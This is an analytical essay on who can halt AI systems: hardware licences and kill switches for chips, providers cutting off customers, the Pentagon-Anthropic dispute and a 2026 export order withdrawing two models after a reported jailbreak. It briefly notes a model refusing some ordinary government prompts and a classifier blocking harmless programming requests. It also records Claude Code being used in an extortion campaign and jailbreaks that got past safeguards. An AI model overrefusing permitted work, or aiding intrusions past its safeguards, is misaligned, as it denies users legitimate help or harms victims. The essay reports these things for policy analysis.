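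Several governments could share the signing power, but because the chips halt unless their licence is renewed, the number of signatures required determines how many governments it takes to halt them. Suppose five governments hold keys. If one signature is enough to renew a licence, the chips halt only if all five refuse. If renewal needs three signatures, three refusals halt them. If it needs all five, any one government can halt them alone. Petrie and colleagues mention all three arrangements. Requiring approval from a majority could reduce one party's control over the off-switch, as Ansari suggests. Ansari suggests the same of requiring approval from all the governments, but that would let each of them shut down the chips.

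The power would be less dangerous if chips could always do some work without a licence. Petrie and colleagues call this a baseline ruleset and compare it to a "bill of rights". It might allow small clusters of chips, or approved models with particular safeguards. Most chips that serve ordinary customers could then run without a licence, and Atlas would keep booking flights if the authority stopped renewing licences. But the authority could then no longer use the licence to stop Atlas, and an approved model might turn out to be dangerous after its approval had become irrevocable.

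### Flaws that stay in the chip

A software company can correct a bad update, though CrowdStrike's customers needed days to recover from one. A mistake in a chip's circuits may last as long as the chip. In Petrie's design, the public key is part of the wiring, so no one can change it by accident or on purpose. This also means the authority can't replace it if someone steals the matching private key.

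Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, a common signature method based on elliptic curves. If someone found a practical way to forge ECDSA signatures, they could license any chip that relied on them. It is unclear whether the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 affect ECDSA. To guard against forgery, Petrie proposes putting several kinds of security circuit on each chip, some using cryptography that resists quantum computers and some using no cryptography.

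Variety makes unauthorised use harder, but each extra circuit can also wrongly halt the chip. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip needs all 10,000 of its circuits and each has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly rejecting a renewal. About 1% of chips would then fail at each renewal, or 1,000 in a data centre with 100,000. A second attempt might succeed if the fault were temporary. Petrie accepts that flaws could block legitimate use and expects ordinary chip-testing methods to control the risk.

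The guarantee processor is easier to repair because its firmware can be updated. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could block the chip if the owner has not installed an update for, say, three months. But whoever signs the updates can change what the chip will do, and a faulty update could halt chips in many countries. Nobody can easily force owners to change the baseline ruleset, which protects them but also means that nobody can reliably fix its bugs.

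Attackers might exploit such flaws to halt chips as well as to unlock them. Barnett and Scher favour building an off-switch for AI development. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how to protect the switch from human hackers and from a misaligned AI that uses it to shut off other AI systems.

### Nvidia's argument with China and with Washington

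In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, the regulator demanded documents about a supposed backdoor that could serve as a remote kill switch. Nvidia denied that the backdoor existed.

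Nvidia's reply in August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also addressed American politicians who wanted such controls. The post points out that Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, and argues that they should never contain kill switches. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, called such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", as GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) reports. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. The post also cites the Clipper chip, a failed American scheme of the 1990s for encryption hardware that the authorities could unlock. *Keys Under Doormats* makes a similar argument.

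Nvidia had a commercial reason to make this argument, because foreign customers may not buy a chip that Washington can turn off, but that does not make it wrong. The Chinese accusation also shows that suspicion alone can do harm, since a buyer cannot easily check billions of transistors for a hidden switch.

Supporters of chip controls reply that Nvidia conflated different things. CNAS had said in its 2024 report that its proposal needed no secret monitoring or insecure "back doors". An operating licence would be a known condition of using the chip, like a licence for commercial software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also treats location checks and offline licensing as separate mechanisms. It describes a licence that slows a chip only under conditions set in advance.

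A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip could be. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because no signal could travel farther and back in that time. A chip in Shenzhen could not pass this test from a server in Kuala Lumpur, some 2,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The argument for such checks rests on the scale of smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

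The supporters are right about location checks, which by themselves only report where a chip is, but their case is weaker for licences. Petrie and colleagues, who favour the technology, write that a licence requirement for general use is "effectively a remote off-switch". Openness and advance conditions make abuse easier to detect, but the authority can still halt the chip by declining to sign a licence. A location check can also become an off-switch if the chip is designed not to run when it cannot confirm where it is. The operator of the trusted servers could then disable a particular chip by ignoring its messages. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the messages anonymous and having chips accept servers run by several states, though they concede that an operator might refuse to answer anonymous messages.

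### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been considering a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, since May 2025. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final defence bill with few changes, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

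Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version offered to the House defence bill in June, sets out the requirements in the most detail. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI data-centre chips have a reliable way to verify whether they have gone illegally to a "destination of concern". The rules would not apply to chips in the United States. The department could record each exported chip's location and user and make companies report chips that fail verification.

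The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the bill as requiring chipmakers to track locations. Under the June text, regular inspections or sworn inventories by a trusted American company could also satisfy the requirement. The department could vary the requirements by region and company, and could waive them if they unduly harmed American competitiveness and other conditions were met.

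The June text does not require chips to have a licence or an off-switch, so a chip found in a smuggler's data centre would keep running. It states that nothing in it directs the department to require anything that may hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", but it does not ban such requirements. Within two years, and annually for three years after that, the department would also have to consider stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and weigh the vulnerabilities they might introduce. It could then make some of them compulsory. Without a clear ban, it is open to argument whether a future administration could use this power to require an off-switch.

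Nvidia has accepted more tracking of its chips. On 30 November 2026 it said that foreign cloud companies specialising in AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Customers install the software on their own servers, and it can estimate a chip's location from signal delays. Shortly before the announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user. The software monitors chips but does not halt them. Nvidia has not said how it would punish companies that refuse to use it, though it could presumably stop selling them chips.

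## Companies that cut off their customers

A model provider can already halt an agent such as Atlas by closing the account of the firm that runs it, whereas chip licences are still a proposal. The provider needs no court order, and the firm can contest the closure only afterwards.

A provider can also block one use of its model, refuse customers from a whole region, or withdraw the model from everyone. Sometimes it blocks a use by accident. In 2025, Anthropic's model, Claude, refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). When a provider withdraws a model from everyone, it is usually retiring an old model after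 giving notice. But a firm that has tested Atlas with that model must test it again with the replacement.

### What the contracts allow

Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend customers who break its rules, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic can also suspend the service if providing it becomes illegal or materially more expensive, or if one of its suppliers cuts it off. Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses, including lost data and profits. A firm could lose its AI agent because of a dispute between two other companies and have no claim against either.

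ConductAtlas' *Service Termination and Suspension Rights* explains that Anthropic can cut off access immediately if it believes a customer has broken the terms, has a legal problem or is in an unsupported country. Anthropic can also close an account for any reason with 30 days' notice.

OpenAI can pause or end a consumer's access at any time without notice, according to ConductAtlas' *Account Termination and Suspension*. Its business customers have had somewhat more protection against product changes. Under a June 2025 copy of the business agreement, OpenAI had to notify them if an update materially reduced what the service could do. They then had five business days to decide whether to leave, and had to give 30 days' notice if they did. These terms did not let them keep using the earlier version.

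ConductAtlas notes that Google's terms allow it to suspend a user's access to its generative AI services. For severe or repeated violations, Google can close the user's whole Google Account, which would also cut off their email.

Appeals are the least developed part of the rules for suspending customers. Anthropic's usage policy specifies neither a notice period nor an appeal process, according to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination for Policy Violations*. In practice, both Anthropic and OpenAI accept appeals from suspended users, but each company reviews its own decisions. A provider also has less incentive than a small firm to prevent a wrongful suspension, because the provider loses only that firm's fees, while the firm may have to close.

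### Who gets cut off, and why

The case for letting AI companies cut off customers is clearest when the customer is a criminal. In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described an extortionist who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services. Claude helped to break into networks, choose which data to steal and decide how much money to demand, sometimes more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a tool to detect similar behaviour.

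This stop passes all four tests for overreach. Its purpose was to end serious harm, it covered only the offender's accounts, and a permanent ban is reasonable for someone who extorts hospitals. The evidence was probably strong, since Anthropic could examine what the extortionist had asked Claude to do, although outsiders have to rely on its account. The extortionist did not complain publicly, but a security tester hired by a hospital to attack its own network might have good reason to complain if banned, because a provider could mistake the tester for an extortionist.

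A provider's purpose is harder to judge when the customer it cuts off is a competitor. Suppliers can normally choose their customers, so cutting one off for commercial reasons is not overreach in itself. It becomes overreach if the provider passes it off as a safety measure, or uses a power that customers accepted only as a defence against abuse.

In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access to its Claude 3 models for Windsurf, the maker of a programming tool. Windsurf's chief executive complained that the company had received less than five days' notice and had wanted to pay for full capacity. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting customers.

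Anthropic did not claim that it cut off Windsurf for safety reasons, and its purpose was legitimate if a supplier may refuse to serve a rival. The evidence for treating Windsurf as a rival was weaker, because OpenAI had not bought the company and the deal collapsed the following month. The scope was also awkward, because the cut affected programmers who had no part in the deal, though they could still use Claude in Windsurf by supplying their own keys. Direct access returned after Cognition bought Windsurf in July, so the cut did not outlast its reason by much. However, five days' notice gave Windsurf very little time to replace a main supplier.

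Anthropic had a firmer contractual basis when it cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude, as *Wired* reported on 1 August 2025. Its terms barred customers from using Claude to build competing products, and it said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard in the industry and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models.

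Anthropic published no evidence of the violation, and OpenAI's reply did not directly address the claim about coding tools. The cutoff was reasonably narrow, because Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests, though Anthropic alone decides how far that exception extends. The exception matters to the public as well as to OpenAI, since rivals are among the few organisations with the skill and motive to find each other's flaws.

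In the third case, Anthropic cut off a whole class of customers. Its consumer terms limit use to the countries and regions it supports, which do not include China. In September 2025, Anthropic also banned companies, wherever they operated, that were more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to help China's military or to train competing models. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the ban would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

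A Singapore company with a Chinese parent could fairly complain that Anthropic had cut it off because of its owner, without accusing it of wrongdoing. It could not get the ban lifted by behaving well, and the ban had no end date. By the usual standard of evidence, this looks like overreach. The best defence is that evidence about individual companies may be impossible to get, because a government that compels a company to hand over data would also keep that secret. Anthropic lost revenue from the ban, which makes a purely commercial motive less likely, though the ban also hampers competitors. Whether the ban is proportionate depends mostly on how likely such compulsion is, which Anthropic did not try to estimate in its announcement.

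A company can have a lawful reason and sound evidence for cutting off its customers and still do it badly. In July 2009 Amazon deleted electronic editions of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles after discovering that the seller had no right to publish them. Amazon refunded the price, but customers complained that it had given no warning, and a student lost the use of his notes on one of the books. Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, called the deletion "stupid".

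The student sued, and in the settlement Amazon promised not to delete books from American customers' devices except in listed circumstances, such as a court order or a need to remove malicious code. Amazon kept the technical ability to delete books but accepted a legal limit on using it. Model providers could make a similar promise about commercial disputes. As with the student's notes, an agent's unfinished work may be worth more than the service the provider withdraws.

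### Could Anthropic switch off the Pentagon's Claude?

In all of these cases except Amazon's, the model ran on servers that the provider could block the customer from using. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, raised the question of whether a vendor can also switch off a model inside a customer's own systems. The department wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and began removing its products.

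An internal memo supporting the designation warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. Government lawyers made the same argument in court that month and added that Anthropic might alter the model beforehand, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Anthropic replied in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it had "no technical means to disable, alter, or influence" Claude once the model was in the department's classified systems.

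The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic only supplies the model and cannot access it after deployment. Anthropic also cannot see the department's prompts. A deployed model does not change on its own, and updating it requires replacing it with a newly trained one, which the department and its cloud providers test first. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and backed away from its claim. On 27 August the court ruled that the designation under one of the two laws was illegal.

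By then the government was arguing mainly that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivering it. Anthropic accepted that it could influence its models before delivery, but argued that a saboteur would have signed the contract quietly, which is a good point about motive. The department's tests also reduce the risk, though they could miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. But the same worry applies to every company that trains a model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect.

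On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as "manipulating" it under that law, whatever the motive. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim about tampering after deployment. The court still relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates.

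Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforced restrictions officials disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith. According to National Law Review, even a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay could count as a supply chain risk under the ruling, because it could deny the government access. If that reading is right, a vendor could lose its defence business for having this ordinary commercial power.

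On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, before the court had decided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

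The arrangement that protected the Pentagon from a remote shutdown also prevented Anthropic from enforcing its own rules. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was only a contract term. If an official had broken it, Anthropic could not have detected the breach directly or intervened.

### Speed and continuity

Providers have good reasons to stop abuse without warning. With a day's notice, the extortionist could have finished stealing the data and opened new accounts. A detailed explanation might also have revealed which behaviour led to detection and helped the next offender avoid it.

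Firms that deploy agents need uninterrupted service and, if a provider cuts them off, an explanation. If the provider suspends the account behind Atlas and says only that the account broke the rules, the firm cannot tell whether someone has stolen its key, an employee has misused the agent or the provider's monitoring has raised a false alarm. Each problem calls for a different response, and the firm may waste days on the wrong one.

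Much of this conflict goes away if the notice period depends on the reason for the stop, since only active abuse calls for instant action. If Anthropic had given Windsurf thirty days' notice, it would have given up some computing power for a month, but no criminal would have benefited. A provider can also usually tell the firm which agent it stopped and which rule the agent broke without revealing how it found out.

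A slow appeal can leave a company with large losses even if it wins. Suppose a travel company's AI agent, Atlas, earns it $20,000 a day, and the provider takes ten days to overturn a mistaken suspension. The company loses $200,000, which it cannot recover if the contract excludes liability. If a first review overturned the suspension within one day, the loss would be $20,000.

### Fallback models and open weights

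A deployer can also protect itself by arranging a second model in advance. When Windsurf lost direct access to Claude, it had other companies' models to offer its users. But a fallback works well only if the deployer has tested it, because an agent built around one model may misread instructions or misuse tools when switched to another.

A second provider also helps less if both are likely to cut the firm off at the same time. Suppose each has a 2% chance of doing so in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.04%. If the main cause is a rule that both apply, such as a ban on customers with certain owners, the chance could be close to 2%. Sanctions could make every provider in a country cut the firm off at once.

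Fallbacks can also undermine justified suspensions. If a thief has taken over Atlas and the provider suspends it, an automatic switch to another model would let the thief keep using it. The firm should switch automatically when a provider's servers fail, but have a person check first if the provider has suspended the agent for abuse.

Open-weight models give firms stronger protection against being cut off by a provider. A firm that has downloaded the published weights can keep running the model on its own or rented servers even if the developer later withdraws it. The firm has to pay for those servers and maintain its own safeguards, and if it rents, the cloud company could still close its account. A firm that cannot tolerate an outage might reasonably use a closed model for most work and keep an open-weight one ready for essential tasks.

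Anthropic could close the extortionist's accounts because the model ran on servers it controlled. If the extortionist had used an open-weight model, somebody would have had to find the servers or block each attack separately. Open weights therefore suit deployers who worry about being wrongly shut down, but they also make it more likely that harmful agents will keep running. Large customers can sometimes get a closed model on servers that the provider cannot reach, as the Pentagon did, but this also makes harmful agents harder to stop.

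### Revocation by the agent's own principal

Another proposal would write the power to revoke into contracts and give it to the agent's principal, the person or company legally responsible for the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) calls its version the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. A registry would link each agent to its principal. Contracts, partly written as code, would set out what the agent may do, and a checkpoint would test each action against them before it goes ahead.

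If the firm revokes Atlas's authority, Atlas's sub-agents lose theirs too. A hotel that does not know about the revocation can rely on an old credential only until it expires. A breach of contract, a ruling by a binding authority or unauthorised copying of the agent can also trigger revocation.

The contract settles whether the firm is bound by what an agent does after its revocation, a question that technical revocation leaves open. Under common law, a principal who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith, unaware that its authority has ended. If courts apply this rule to AI agents, the firm might owe a hotel for a room that Atlas booked after its revocation. Blycha and colleagues would have the contract treat a recorded revocation as notice to the hotel and decide who bears any loss in the meantime. The system would log when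 the authority ended and when the agent stopped, so the parties could measure the gap. These terms would cover people outside the contract only if legislation extended them.

The parties can also agree in advance on notice periods and time to fix a breach. They can agree to restrict the agent's powers when shutting it down completely would do too much harm. Such terms would have helped Windsurf, and companies could put them in an ordinary contract today. The terms need an exception for theft and other active abuse.

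However, a principal's power to revoke an agent's authority does not limit the model provider's power to cut off service. If the provider closes the firm's account, Atlas stops working even though its legal authority is intact. A provider could sign a contract restricting its right to stop service, but a large one has little reason to offer this to a small customer. The design also adds a central system that attackers could seize. Blycha and colleagues list the governance of that system and of the registry among their open questions, along with testing the design in practice.

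## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. By the night of the order, it had withdrawn them from all customers worldwide. Nolan reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that the United States had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

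### From release to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic says the model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for general use. Its protections included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous hacking requests and block the answers.

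The Trump administration and Anthropic already distrusted each other, partly because of their dispute over the Pentagon's use of Claude. A few weeks before the release, officials had also learned that a foreign telecommunications company with suspected links to China had access to Mythos. The White House says it then threatened Anthropic with export controls, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company cut off the telecoms firm without any such threat.

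The June dispute began with Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials and then to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

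On Friday 12 June, officials pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to take the model down voluntarily. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow and asked for more time and information, according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then sent a letter forbidding Anthropic to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm Eastern time.

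### How much notice Anthropic had

Accounts differ on how much notice Anthropic got because the government made a demand by phone and then sent a written order. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the letter. That figure comes from the earlier phone call. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. That deadline would have passed at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the letter arrived.

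The letter is better documented. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, puts its arrival at 5:21 pm, and Anthropic later wrote that the order took effect immediately. Bloomberg obtained the letter, and the sentence it quotes in an article reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) requires a licence before any export and contains no grace period. Anthropic took a little over four and a half hours to carry out the order.

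Accounts of the phone calls still conflict. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate, while a person close to the company said there was only a deadline. The 90-minute figure comes from anonymous sources on Anthropic's side, who also say officials gave no details of the threat. Anthropic did have some information, however, because Amazon had already told it about the jailbreak.

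### Why a ban on foreigners stopped everyone

The order formally applied only to foreigners, whom US export rules define as anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, wherever they are. It therefore covered a doctor in Lyon, a visiting student in Boston and many of Anthropic's own engineers. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Guessing was also risky, because the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026).

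Agents make this kind of sorting harder. Suppose Atlas, the travel agent, had run on Fable 5, and one of the firm's employees was in the United States on a work visa. Atlas sends all its requests through the firm's account, so Anthropic would have known which firm was asking but not which employee wanted the trip. Anthropic could have asked every business customer to certify the nationality of its users, but it could hardly have done so in one evening.

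The total withdrawal was also close to what officials had asked for on the phone. Export law let Commerce restrict only foreigners' access, but Anthropic could not apply the restriction selectively, so it had the effect of a recall. It is unclear whether Commerce expected this, but one official said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

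### The staged return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. The talks resumed, and on 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. More than 100 American institutions regained access, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

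The second letter was much easier to apply than the first because Anthropic no longer had to know the nationality of the person using an account. It had to know which organisation held the account, which any provider knows.

Fable 5 stayed offline while Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases and that blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, citing an evaluation of the models' current risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day.

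### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's first letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Export rules mostly apply to published lists of goods and technologies. But with such a letter, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

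The letter cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. The letter also cited a regulation about the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

It is much less clear what Anthropic exports when someone abroad types a question and gets an answer. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, considered three possibilities in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written on 15 June, before the legal basis for the order was public.

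The first is the model's weights, which fit export law best because they are the technology itself. Customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would reach only Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom Anthropic might need to fix the jailbreak.

The model's answers might also count as technology under the rules, which define it to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon could therefore qualify. This would support blocking dangerous answers, but it would support cutting off every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch those answers, which was the point the two sides disagreed about.

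Access to the running model is the weakest basis of the three. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. Rozenshtein still thought the order's legal framework was "facially plausible" (plausible at first sight), but called the order a "standardless" letter and argued that Congress should set proper rules.

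Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay written after Bloomberg published the letter, is more sceptical. A "deemed export" can occur inside the United States, but only when someone releases controlled technology to a foreigner. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

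Commerce could reply that access to Fable 5 eventually gives the technology away, because a rival can train its own model on enough of Fable 5's answers, a process called distillation. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. An engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished version, but the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished version as a deemed export.

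The essay also objects to relying on the model's answers. Lutnick's letter restricted two named models but did not identify any dangerous answers or the controlled items they would help someone build. The regulation the letter cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country.

Both analyses treat weights as something export law can control and express doubt that access alone is an export, so they agree more than their conclusions suggest. The Harvard Law Review essay has the better argument about the letter Lutnick actually sent, and BIS's own record supports it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A letter restricting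 specific kinds of hacking assistance would have fitted Rozenshtein's second theory better and would have stopped far less.

The courts may never decide the question, because Commerce withdrew the order a week after it was challenged. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company that used Fable 5, asked a federal court on 23 June to vacate the order. Commerce did not concede the legal point when it withdrew the order, so it could rely on the same theory again. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act is one attempt to give such orders a clearer basis in statute.

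### The case for the order

Anthropic said that only safeguards separated Fable 5 from a model too dangerous for general release, so a flaw in them was serious in principle. Amazon, which gave the warning, was a credible source because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little financial reason to exaggerate. A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

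That Friday, officials could not know whether the jailbreak was narrow or the first sign of a wider one. Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. If this was the beginning of one, attackers could have used it over the weekend, and switching off the model afterwards would not have undone any break-ins.

It can make sense to withdraw models before knowing how serious a jailbreak is, but that uncertainty becomes a weaker justification the longer the withdrawal lasts. Suppose, as an invented example, that withdrawing the models costs $50 million a day and leaving a serious jailbreak open would cost $10 billion. A two-day withdrawal costs $100 million, so it is worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance that the jailbreak is serious. An 18-day withdrawal costs $900 million, so the chance would have to be more than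 9%. By then, officials should also know much more about the jailbreak.

Amodei had also argued for a similar power in an essay published two days before the order, saying the government should be able to block models that outside testing found unacceptably risky. Officials told Politico they were baffled that someone who had compared the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb would not take the model down to fix a known flaw.

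### The case against it

Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak revealed no capability unique to Fable 5. By its account, Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic is right, a Chinese spy agency could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

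Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this conclusion, and its first account was less complete than its second. On 12 June, the company described the findings as a few minor flaws that were already known. It did not mention the exploit code until 30 June.

Some outside experts objected to the order. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read a copy of Amazon's report that Anthropic provided and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Moussouris thought the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders ask, and that the model had answered as it should. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

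These comparisons show what the jailbreak produced in Amazon's tests. They are weaker evidence of what a determined attacker might have produced with it later, which was presumably the government's worry. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level.

The order's critics have a stronger argument when they say it hurt defenders. Organisations were using Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers found them. Losing the model for two weeks slowed that work, while attackers kept their other tools. The critics can also point out that the government published no finding that would let anyone weigh this harm against the danger.

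The public evidence supports pausing Fable 5 for a few days while Anthropic and the government examined the jailbreak. It gives much less support for withdrawing Mythos 5 from vetted American defenders until 26 June.

### Was it overreach?

The four tests of overreach are purpose, evidence, scope and duration. The letter's stated purpose was to keep the models from foreign military intelligence services, a normal aim of export controls. Officials gave reporters other security reasons, including the jailbreak and the need to harden government systems. One source told Semafor that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos (Albergotti, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). Anthropic says officials did not raise this suspicion when they discussed the order. The *Washington Post* reported that the National Security Agency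 had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak was probably not the only reason.

The evidence of a punitive motive is circumstantial. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over the Pentagon contract, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might come down to "an attitude fix". David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, denied that the order had any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

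An executive order of 2 June had invited AI companies to voluntarily show the government new models before release. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that path, according to S&P Global (2026). If the stop was meant to push other companies into the voluntary scheme, it went beyond its stated purpose, though Kessler may have been describing only a side effect. On the record, the stop's purpose looks mainly legitimate, but there is some doubt because the government has not said which military-intelligence uses it feared or how much weight each reason carried.

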